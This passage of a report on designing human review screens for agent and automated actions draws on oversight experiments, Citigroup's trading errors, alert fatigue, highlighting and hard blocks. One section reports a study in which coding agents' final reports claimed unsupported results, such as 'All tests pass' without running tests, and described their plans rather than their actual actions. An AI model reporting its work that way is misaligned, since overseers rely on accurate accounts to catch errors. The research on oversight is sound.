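In a working system, an automated monitor would track which files the agent used to make each new file and supply these statements. It would sometimes miss a violation.

The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts so that the experiment could separate the effect of arranging information from the effect of adding it. If the consequence screen had also given a verdict, reviewers might have done better just by following it. The log already recorded that the agent had selected raw rows, and the consequence screen only connected that step to the file and the pending transfer.

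### Fewer wrongful approvals, and slightly fewer legitimate ones

| Screen | Wrongful approvals | Legitimate approvals | d′ | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

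Comprehension is the share of questions about the request that reviewers answered correctly. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more demanding work.

The d′ values are a rough calculation from the pooled decisions. With the consequence screen, reviewers stopped 75.8% of the faulty requests and 14.2% of the legitimate ones, so d′ = 0.70 − (−1.07) = 1.77. Pooling treats 20 people as one reviewer, although some will have been more cautious or skilful than others.

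Reviewers with more evidence were better at telling faulty requests from legitimate ones, but they also refused more readily. Their decision threshold fell from 1.38 with the plain prompt to 1.15 with the log and 1.07 with the consequence screen. If reviewers with the log had been as strict as those with the consequence screen, but no better at telling the requests apart, their wrongful approvals would have fallen only from 32.5% to about 30%. Greater strictness therefore accounts for roughly a third of the difference in wrongful approvals between the two screens.

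Most of the improvement came with the log screen, before a consequence statement was added. Wrongful approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors if every decision was independent. That is fairly strong evidence that reviewers need more than a description of the action. But the log screen added the user's instructions and the agent's history together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Rereading "summary totals only" may have prompted some people to ask what was in the file. A company with no usable history of its agent's work can still display the original instruction, which takes almost no work.

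The extra evidence took time to read. The median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the plain prompt, and the workload score was 17 points higher. The consequence screen left reviewers with less to piece together but nearly as much to read. It saved about five seconds compared with the log (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0), but reviewers found it almost as demanding.

### Whether the consequence statement helped

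The comparison between the last two screens is the most interesting in the experiment but also the least certain. After adjusting for differences such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It includes zero, so the statement may have prevented many errors or none. Legitimate approvals fell by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5.

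A power calculation shows how much larger the experiment should have been. Suppose the true rates of wrongful approval are the observed ones, 32.5% and 24.17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each screen needs n independent decisions about faulty requests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.325 × 0.675 + 0.2417 × 0.7583) ÷ (0.325 − 0.2417)² ≈ 455

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The experiment collected 120 such decisions per screen, which gave it only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

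Even that is optimistic, because the decisions weren't independent. Each volunteer judged six faulty requests, and a careless person will tend to approve several of them. At six decisions each, 455 independent decisions per screen would require 76 people. A correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person would multiply that requirement by 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, giving about 114 people per screen instead of 20.

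A statement that connects earlier steps should help most with cumulative violations, but wrongful approvals fell almost as much for local violations, where there is nothing to connect. With the consequence screen instead of the log, they fell from 29 of 80 to 22 of 80 for cumulative violations (8.75 percentage points) and from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40 for local ones (7.5 points). The groups are too small to rule out a real difference between these reductions, but the results don't show that the statement worked as its designers intended. It may have helped partly by putting the important facts near the buttons.

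Reviewers wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests, whichever screen they used, when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much. If an agent copies raw rows into a spreadsheet, pastes the spreadsheet into a document and exports the document as a PDF, the reviewer may need to see each conversion to believe that the PDF contains the rows.

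### Reviewing a web agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), most of them from Microsoft Research, got less encouraging results with a different kind of task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, they ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its usual screen lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

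In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Among the finished attempts, the outcome was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

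Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries by hand for the second study, which asked participants to judge finished answers. The Flowchart drew the agent's main actions in order. The Citation summary explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. The full log remained available.

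| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it looks the same whether the agent read the right or the wrong price on the right website. With the Specification, participants had to consider what a correct answer required, but some felt lost without the order of events, and participants went back to the full log more often than with the other summaries. Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so the Specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot.

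For the third study, the researchers linked the Specification to the log, so that clicking a requirement scrolled to the text and screenshot that supported it. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the evidence was missing, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this linked screen and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

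| | Ordinary log | Linked screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the linked screen (g = −0.65), although the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The overall gain in accuracy was small and just as uncertain (g = 0.18). It came entirely from two fewer wrongful rejections, as participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either screen.

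The effect on confidence is more worrying. People who missed an error were over a point more confident with the linked screen than with the ordinary log (g = 0.85, with an interval that barely excludes zero). With the log, they were 1.4 points less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, and a company could have used that gap to send hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. The gap disappeared with the linked screen, although the comparison is based on only 11 missed errors per screen.

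Confidence was also a poor guide in a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed a defect when it made the checks fail, but when the checks passed despite the defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident.

### Why better-organised evidence doesn't always help

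The experiment by Hossain and colleagues and the third Microsoft study both compared a log with a more organised screen. One found that the detection rate rose from 67.5% to 75.8%, though its interval includes the possibility of no gain. The other found no change across 24 wrong answers per screen. Neither study was large enough to establish or rule out an improvement of eight percentage points, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

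The reviewers' tasks also differed. The invoice reviewer had to compare one written restriction with one effect, and a single accurate statement could show both. The Microsoft participants had to decide whether the answer to an open question was right. The agent might have misread a page, made a poor assumption or never visited the best source, and no list of requirements covers every possible error. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have made up for some of the ordinary log's weaknesses.

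Another difference is that Hossain and colleagues took their facts from recorded events, while the researchers in the third Microsoft study based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning. A requirement that the agent wrongly concluded it had met therefore received a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

Hossain and colleagues did find that confidence matched accuracy better with their consequence screen. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143 with the screen (lower is better). But the score covers all decisions and can improve just because people are right more often. It doesn't show how confident people were in the errors they still missed, so it doesn't conflict with the Microsoft result.

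Zhang and colleagues' test of their system, HANSEL, resembles the Microsoft study. HANSEL selects the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen participants checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with a list of source links. Both screens included the agent's steps. When participants reached the right answer, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. People using source links often repeated the agent's search themselves, which was slower but worked nearly as well.

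Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *From Review to Reuse*. Their software, Trace2Flow, draws an agent's completed steps as a graph, and the user can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people judged whether an agent had completed its tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 with an ordinary chat view.

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the user's prompt mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed with the graph, and one of six without it. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a European location. The graph looked normal, and three of six people caught the error with it, compared with two of six without it. A graph of the Arden Tools payment could show that nobody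 had called the supplier, but the forged letter would look like any other input.

The Trace2Flow experiment probably made the graph look better than it is, for two reasons. Every task contained an error, so the experiment could not measure wrongful rejections. The chat view also omitted many of the details that people could open in the graph. The comparison is therefore more like Hossain and colleagues' change from a plain prompt to a log, which also brought a large improvement, than their change from the log to the consequence screen.

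People who compared sources, such as the user's instructions and the agent's output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, but the finding suggests that one useful test of a review screen is whether it makes such comparisons easy.

### What a summary may hide

An agent's own summary leaves out most of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their action logs in 5,115 real work sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. A language model that read only the report recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the log.

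Some omissions are harmless, since a report should be shorter than the log. But the reports tended to match what the agent had done only when it followed its plan. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the agent's actions. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan might therefore be reassured by a match in the sessions that need attention.

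Agents also claimed results that their logs did not support. One reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but not running them, and another reported sending its changes to a shared server when the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a screen should link such a claim to the action that verified it, and mark the claim if there is none. For a payment, "bank details confirmed" should link to the record of the phone call that confirmed them.

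An accurate summary can also leave out choices the agent made. The aquarium calculation depended on the family's state of residence and the day of the visit, and the agent assumed both without asking. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to see such assumptions, along with what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A company's payment agent might assume that an invoice in dollars means US dollars, or that the latest of two purchase orders is the valid one. The screen should list an assumption if a different one would change the amount, the recipient or the need for the payment.

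For the Arden Tools payment, a consequence screen could look like this:

> **This payment would send $480,000 to an account that the company knows about only from the sender of the invoice.**
>
> Company rule: "Confirm new bank details with the supplier before the first payment."
>
> - Nine days ago, the agent read a letter attached to an email and changed the supplier's account. [Open email] [Open change]
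> - Seven days ago, the same email address sent the $480,000 invoice. [Open invoice]
> - Today, the agent matched the invoice to a purchase order and prepared this payment. [Open order]
>
> **Not found:** a call to the supplier, or any earlier record of the new account.
>
> [Open all 63 steps]

The reviewer can check this headline against three events and a written rule. An explanation of a risk score would instead describe why a model rated the payment as suspicious. The headline contains no accusation of fraud, because a supplier that had really changed banks could produce the same history.

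Each link has to open the original email or record, not the agent's quotation from it. *LEDGER* (2026) describes software that does this for data analysis, tracing a figure in an agent's report back through the tables and cleaning steps to the source file. Links to the full log also let the reviewer look for anything missing from the summary, though few people will read 63 steps for every payment.

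The headline belongs above the list because people have to recognise that a decision needs thought before they examine the evidence. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The method of supervision had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that people's interventions depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement.

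A prominent statement will also mislead people when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues gave volunteers only accurate statements, and they consider it necessary to test false or incomplete ones next. A company can run a small version of that test with its own staff by including practice requests in a training session. Some requests would have a headline stating that the supplier had confirmed its new account, but the linked record would contain only a reply from the suspicious email address. The company could then count how many reviewers opened the record before approving the payment.

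## Warnings, highlighting and blocked actions

A review screen can also interrupt the reviewer with a warning, highlight part of a request, or block the request. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London received 711 warnings about one basket of share orders and released $196 billion of it anyway. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million for weak trading controls.

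### Citigroup's 711 warnings

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the dollar value of the basket of shares and another for the number of share-index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 share orders totalling $444 billion.

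The trader checked the size, but in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

The system then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. Reading the rest would have meant scrolling through another 39 screenfuls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the recipient can override. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

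The hard blocks applied to any individual share order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders worth $248 billion and left the other 291 in the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion.

A trading algorithm began selling the shares in small portions, and controls later in the process suspended most of the orders. About ten minutes into the selling, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw that the desk's position was badly wrong, and cancelled the basket at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and an index of European shares dropped just over 4% during the selling.

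The FCA called the warning window "poorly designed", and the PRA criticised how easily traders could click through it. Both regulators treated the lack of a hard block on the basket's total value as the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. London had only a soft block on the total, at $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list of 711 and didn't give the total because of the missing price data. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the bank's term for a basket's total value.

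### One statement about the total

The intended basket would probably have raised few warnings or none. Its total was below $100 million, and its average order would have been about $166,000, far below the soft limit of $50 million per order. Hundreds of warnings were therefore a strong sign that something was wrong with the basket as a whole. The window instead listed 711 separate problems, most of them about one order and one limit. A single statement could have replaced the list:

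> **This basket would sell $444 billion of shares. The warning limit is $100 million.**
>
> You entered 58,000,000 as a number of index units. To sell $58,000,000 of shares, use the "Notional" field.
>
> [Cancel the whole basket] [Ask the desk head to release it]

However, the trader then accepted a confirmation that, unlike the final warning before the Revlon payment, did state the amount. The total shown was $196 billion, more than 3,000 times too large, and the confirmation still didn't prevent the error. But it appeared after the trader had seen what looked like the right number elsewhere, and it included no limit or earlier basket for comparison. The proposed statement includes the limit, which might help. Even so, a person who believes they have already checked a figure may not read it again, so a company shouldn't rely on a statement alone for its largest actions.

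Missing price data prevented the system from calculating the figure for its most important warning, yet the system let the trader override that warning along with the rest. It should also have held the basket until it had the total, which it was already displaying in other fields.

### Why most warnings are false

A trader who clicks through warnings may have learned from experience that they seldom matter. When errors are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are faulty, and its detector flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 legitimate payments, or about 200. The share of its alerts that are right is:

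9 ÷ (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

This detector has a d′ of about 3.3, nearly twice what volunteers achieved with the best screen tested by Hossain and colleagues, but reviewers still get about 22 false alerts for every true one. Catching the tenth faulty payment would raise the share of correct alerts only to 5% (10 of 210). Cutting false flags from 2% of legitimate payments to 0.2% would instead raise it to 31%.

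Hospital software that warns about dangerous drug combinations has the same problem. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so most of the overrides were apparently sound. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others concerned risks that doctors were already managing or that didn't matter for that patient.

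Given these figures, it is hard to blame people for overriding warnings. With the payment detector above, a perfect reviewer would override 96% of the alerts. A company that wants fewer overrides has to remove false alerts, and a few rules may cause most of them. At the teaching hospital, prescriptions that combined two particular types of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the alerts. A payments team can count the alerts from each of its own rules and start with the rule that interrupts people most often.

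### Ranking, grouping and grading

Even after a company removes many false alerts, reviewers may still have more alerts than they can read. Citigroup lost money this way in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

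Staff responded to alerts one after another on a monitoring screen that did not rank alerts by value or link related orders. They split the purchase into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares, but saw the alert about the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase had pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. Its internal review recommended ranking alerts by value and urgency. The recommendation was sensible, but it was a response to one loss and did not test whether ranking works.

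Expected loss, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of a fault, is a better basis for ranking payments than value alone. Ranking by value alone could put a $41,000 payment to a thief below a routine $2 million tax payment. A 10% chance of losing $41,000 (an expected loss of $4,100) should rank above a 0.1% chance of losing $2 million ($2,000). The ranking should also account for deadlines, because a reviewer can't stop a payment that has already gone.

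Grouping alerts gives reviewers less to read. Most of the 646 soft warnings in the 2022 incident concerned orders that were too large in dollars or relative to a share's usual daily trading, so two lines with counts and totals could have covered nearly all of them. But if one of the 646 had concerned a share that sanctions prohibit the bank from trading, a line about large orders would have hidden it. Software should therefore group only alerts with the same cause and remedy. For the Arden Tools payment, the new account, the unfamiliar phone number and the emailed letter belong together because one call to the supplier could settle all three, but the missing second approval needs its own line.

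Graded alerts treat serious problems differently from minor ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a study in which Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted the most severe warnings 100% of the time at the hospital that graded its alerts and 34% of the time at the one that didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and 100% acceptance is so unusual that clinicians at the first hospital may have been unable to override the most severe warnings.

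Labeling an alert as severe doesn't ensure that people heed it. Prescribers at the teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of alerts marked "very severe". The top grade has to be rare, and the interface has to handle it differently from lower grades. For example, a company might list a minor price difference without interrupting anyone, require a reason for releasing an unusually large payment, and block a payment that lacks an approval.

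### What a mark does to unmarked errors

Highlighting a suspicious detail may make reviewers less likely to notice a different one. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that in earlier experiments correct marks helped people find cancers, while incorrect marks made their search worse. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area first and other areas less. In one experiment, an incorrect mark also made participants more likely to find a cancer but judge it benign, though other experiments from the same laboratory didn't always show this.

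Kunar tested two ways to reduce the harm. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them. When they saw the marks only after searching the image, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey that shows how searches by radiologists and by software can complement each other. Practising radiologists detected 41 of 49 cancers, and the software marked 40. Using the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, which matches a rise from 41 to 49. If that is what happened, the radiologists found all nine cancers that the software left unmarked, and the software marked all eight that they had missed. Nobody knows how many cancers both missed. The radiologists also had to reject 97.4% of the software's marks, and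 the share of women they called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Marks can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, like the red banner on every payment in the earlier example. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested readers on old X-rays from women who later developed cancer. With marks, readers detected 30.7% of the hardest-to-see cancers, up from 22.3% without them, but they also recalled 23.9% of women without cancer, up from 16.9%. Calculated from these rates, d′, a measure of how well readers distinguished the two groups, was about 0.2 with or without marks. The software had marked about 82% of the cancer-free cases, so a mark carried little information.

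A warning's prominence may also affect reviewers' decisions. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which covers 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones, readers were more likely to recall normal cases with larger marks. The areas inside those marks may have looked more suspicious, so this doesn't prove that size influenced the readers. Still, it is a reason not to make a payment warning bigger or redder than the evidence justifies.

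An AI agent's choices can direct attention in much the same way. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight. They could pause the video, let the agent continue, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed.

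In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. In two they avoided it less often, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. For the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Some of the gain came from caution, because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoidance. Every task contained a dark pattern, so the study can't show how often such caution would stop legitimate work.

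People also noticed manipulation less often when overseeing the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, but the interviews support it. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". An approval request can narrow attention even more, because it may show only the chosen product. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices, which a purchasing agent's request could easily include.

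Suppose the screen highlights only the amount of the Arden Tools payment. The reviewer remembers that the factory ordered a large machine, decides this explains the amount, and never looks at the bank account. Kunar's results suggest letting people examine the payment before the highlights appear. That conflicts with putting a prominent statement at the top of the screen to help people recognise a risky request. A company with two approvers can do both by showing the warnings to the first approver immediately and to the second only after they have recorded a provisional decision.

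### Repeated warnings

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence of it in brain activity and behaviour. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises a brain-scanning experiment in which the response had weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for images of ordinary software.

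A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean that someone will miss an error, but behavioural experiments suggest that repetition does make people more likely to miss things. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up box repeatedly and then changed a line of its text. When nothing drew attention to that line, people who had seen the box many times were only a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it a few times.

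Changing a warning's appearance can restore some attention. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* recommends "polymorphic" warnings, whose look changes repeatedly. The benefit may not last, though. In an experiment by Kim and Wogalter, people became more alert when they saw a new design, but were habituated again when the old one returned. Reviewers also work faster if a payment screen always shows the amount and the account in the same place, so a company could vary only the warning and keep the payment details fixed.

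Some warnings remain effective despite the risk of habituation. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes modern browser warnings about dangerous websites as extremely effective, citing a study of more than 25 million warning displays. They interrupt the user before the page loads. Most people probably rarely see them, unlike a payments clerk whose detector is wrong 96% of the time.

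### Making people read or retype the key value

Interrupting people helps more when they have to engage with the fact that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (*Your Attention Please*, 2013) tested this on 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games. The third game's website asked them to install software. Some participants saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft", and others saw "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the o's. The installation box came in 12 versions, most of which tried to draw attention to the publisher's name.

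In a separate experiment, participants responded to the same dialog box repeatedly. One line in the box showed how many they had dismissed, until it changed to an instruction to click "No" instead of "Yes". The last column below shows how many participants followed this instruction the first time. The other figures are calculated from the counts in the installation experiment.

| Design | Refused false publisher | Refused real publisher | d′ | Noticed change after many repetitions |
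|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 39% | 37% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Pop-up asking people to look at the name | 45% | 32% | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Bright highlight | 61% | 35% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short delay | 69% | 40% | 0.7 | 59% |
| Retyping the text | 68% | 40% | 0.7 | 73% |

People with the plain box refused the false publisher about as often as the real one, so they had hardly used the name. The bright highlight worked well for people who saw it once but was no better than the plain box after many repetitions. A company that tests a new highlight for a single afternoon could easily miss this. Retyping lost the least effectiveness with repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, only the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text worked as well after many repetitions as after a few.

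Hospitals have tested confirmation screens as a way to stop doctors from entering orders in the wrong patient's electronic record. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three screens and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One screen showed the patient's name, gender and age for the clinician to confirm with a click, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Another stayed locked until the clinician entered the patient's initials, gender and age. The third was the ordinary screen. Compared with the ordinary screen, confirming with a click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and entering the details reduced them by 40%.

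Adelman and colleagues counted an error when a clinician placed an order, quickly withdrew it, and placed it for another patient. Of the 223 such events checked, 170 were actual mix-ups. The measure misses errors that nobody noticed, so the effect on those is unknown. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar drop of 35% after an eight-week project introduced re-entry in an emergency department, but the project compared only the periods before and after the change.

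Retyping makes people read a value, but they may not realise that it is wrong. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft", 31 installed the software anyway, and 23 of those could pick out the odd spelling afterwards. Of the 53 people who installed it after seeing the plain box, only 9 could pick out the spelling. Some people in the installation experiments felt safe because they had antivirus software. A payments reviewer may likewise assume that the bank would have stopped a fraud.

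The value the reviewer types should therefore come from somewhere other than the screen. After calling Arden Tools, the reviewer could type the account number exactly as the supplier read it out, without seeing the number in the request, and the software would compare the two. Citigroup's system could have asked the trader for the intended total in dollars before displaying its own. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have found the mismatch with $444 billion. The experiments tested only copying a displayed value, so a company should try this method on a small scale first.

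Retyping also stops legitimate actions. In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to read every file on the computer. Retyping the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but also cut approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. A ten-second delay had a similar effect, with 19% approving the dangerous request and 24% the harmless one. Only about 30 people saw each version, so these rates are rough. Paid reviewers can't abandon a payment as easily as players can abandon a game, but they can leave it in the queue.

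An interface can keep some facts in view without interrupting the reviewer. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* analyzed more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The study didn't assign photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways. A payment screen could similarly display the supplier's old and new bank details, and require retyping only for large payments to an unconfirmed account.

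### What a hard block costs

A hard block works even when the reviewer isn't paying attention. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup applied the $4 billion limit on a basket's total value to its London desk. It also cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

A $4 billion limit is about 69 times the basket the trader intended, so an order with one extra zero ($580 million) would pass. A much lower limit would stop legitimate trades. A company can instead set a hard block for amounts it would never intend and a soft block for merely unusual amounts.

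If the parts of an action depend on each other, the software should also block or release them together. Citigroup's system blocked 58 orders and let the other 291 go ahead, although the same typing error had produced all of them. Even if the remaining amounts had been right, the trader would have had a basket missing 58 stocks. In the 2018 incident, the exchange was right to block each order, but the loss occurred because staff sent the purchase again without the sale.

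Hard blocks can do harm by stopping actions that should go ahead. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" for doctors who prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, though none came to harm, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months. A company can also have good reason to make a payment that its rules normally forbid, for example to an emergency repair firm that has no purchase order.

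Strict blocks can also encourage workarounds, as hospitals have found. Official American guidance once recommended limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a randomised trial and several other studies found that this didn't reduce errors. Clinicians reported using colleagues' login details to get round the limit, and the new guidance drops the recommendation. In a payments team, sharing logins would be worse than the original problem, because it would make the record of who approved what unreliable.

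The break-even calculation for missing delivery records also applies to the detector's alerts. If each delay to a legitimate payment costs $1,000, blocking and investigating all 209 flagged payments is worthwhile when the nine faulty ones average more than about $22,000. If each delay costs $50,000, because suppliers stop deliveries or a factory stands idle, the faulty payments would have to average more than $1.1 million.

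Companies can limit the disruption blocks cause by making them quick to lift. For the $480,000 payment, the screen could stop the reviewer from releasing the money but let the finance director do so once the record shows a call to Arden Tools. Someone should be available to make that decision during working hours and on public holidays. On the morning of Citigroup's error, the team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders.

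Limits need regular review. Another of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. The FCA concluded that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders. A temporary limit should therefore have an expiry date, so that the system restores the stricter setting unless someone renews the looser one.

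## Risk scores and explanations

Alerts often come from a statistical model that gives each payment a risk score. A company can use the score only to choose which payments a person reviews, or it can also show the score to the reviewer, perhaps with a list of reasons. In the most realistic experiment so far, professional fraud analysts worked faster with a score, but adding reasons slowed them down and did not measurably improve their decisions.

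### How a model produces a score and its reasons

The robust z-score for the Arden Tools payment used only the amount and the supplier's history. A fraud model can combine hundreds of features, including the age of the account, the time of day and the number of recent payments. Developers train it on past cases that investigators have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Many of these models consist of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number, and the model combines the numbers into one score.

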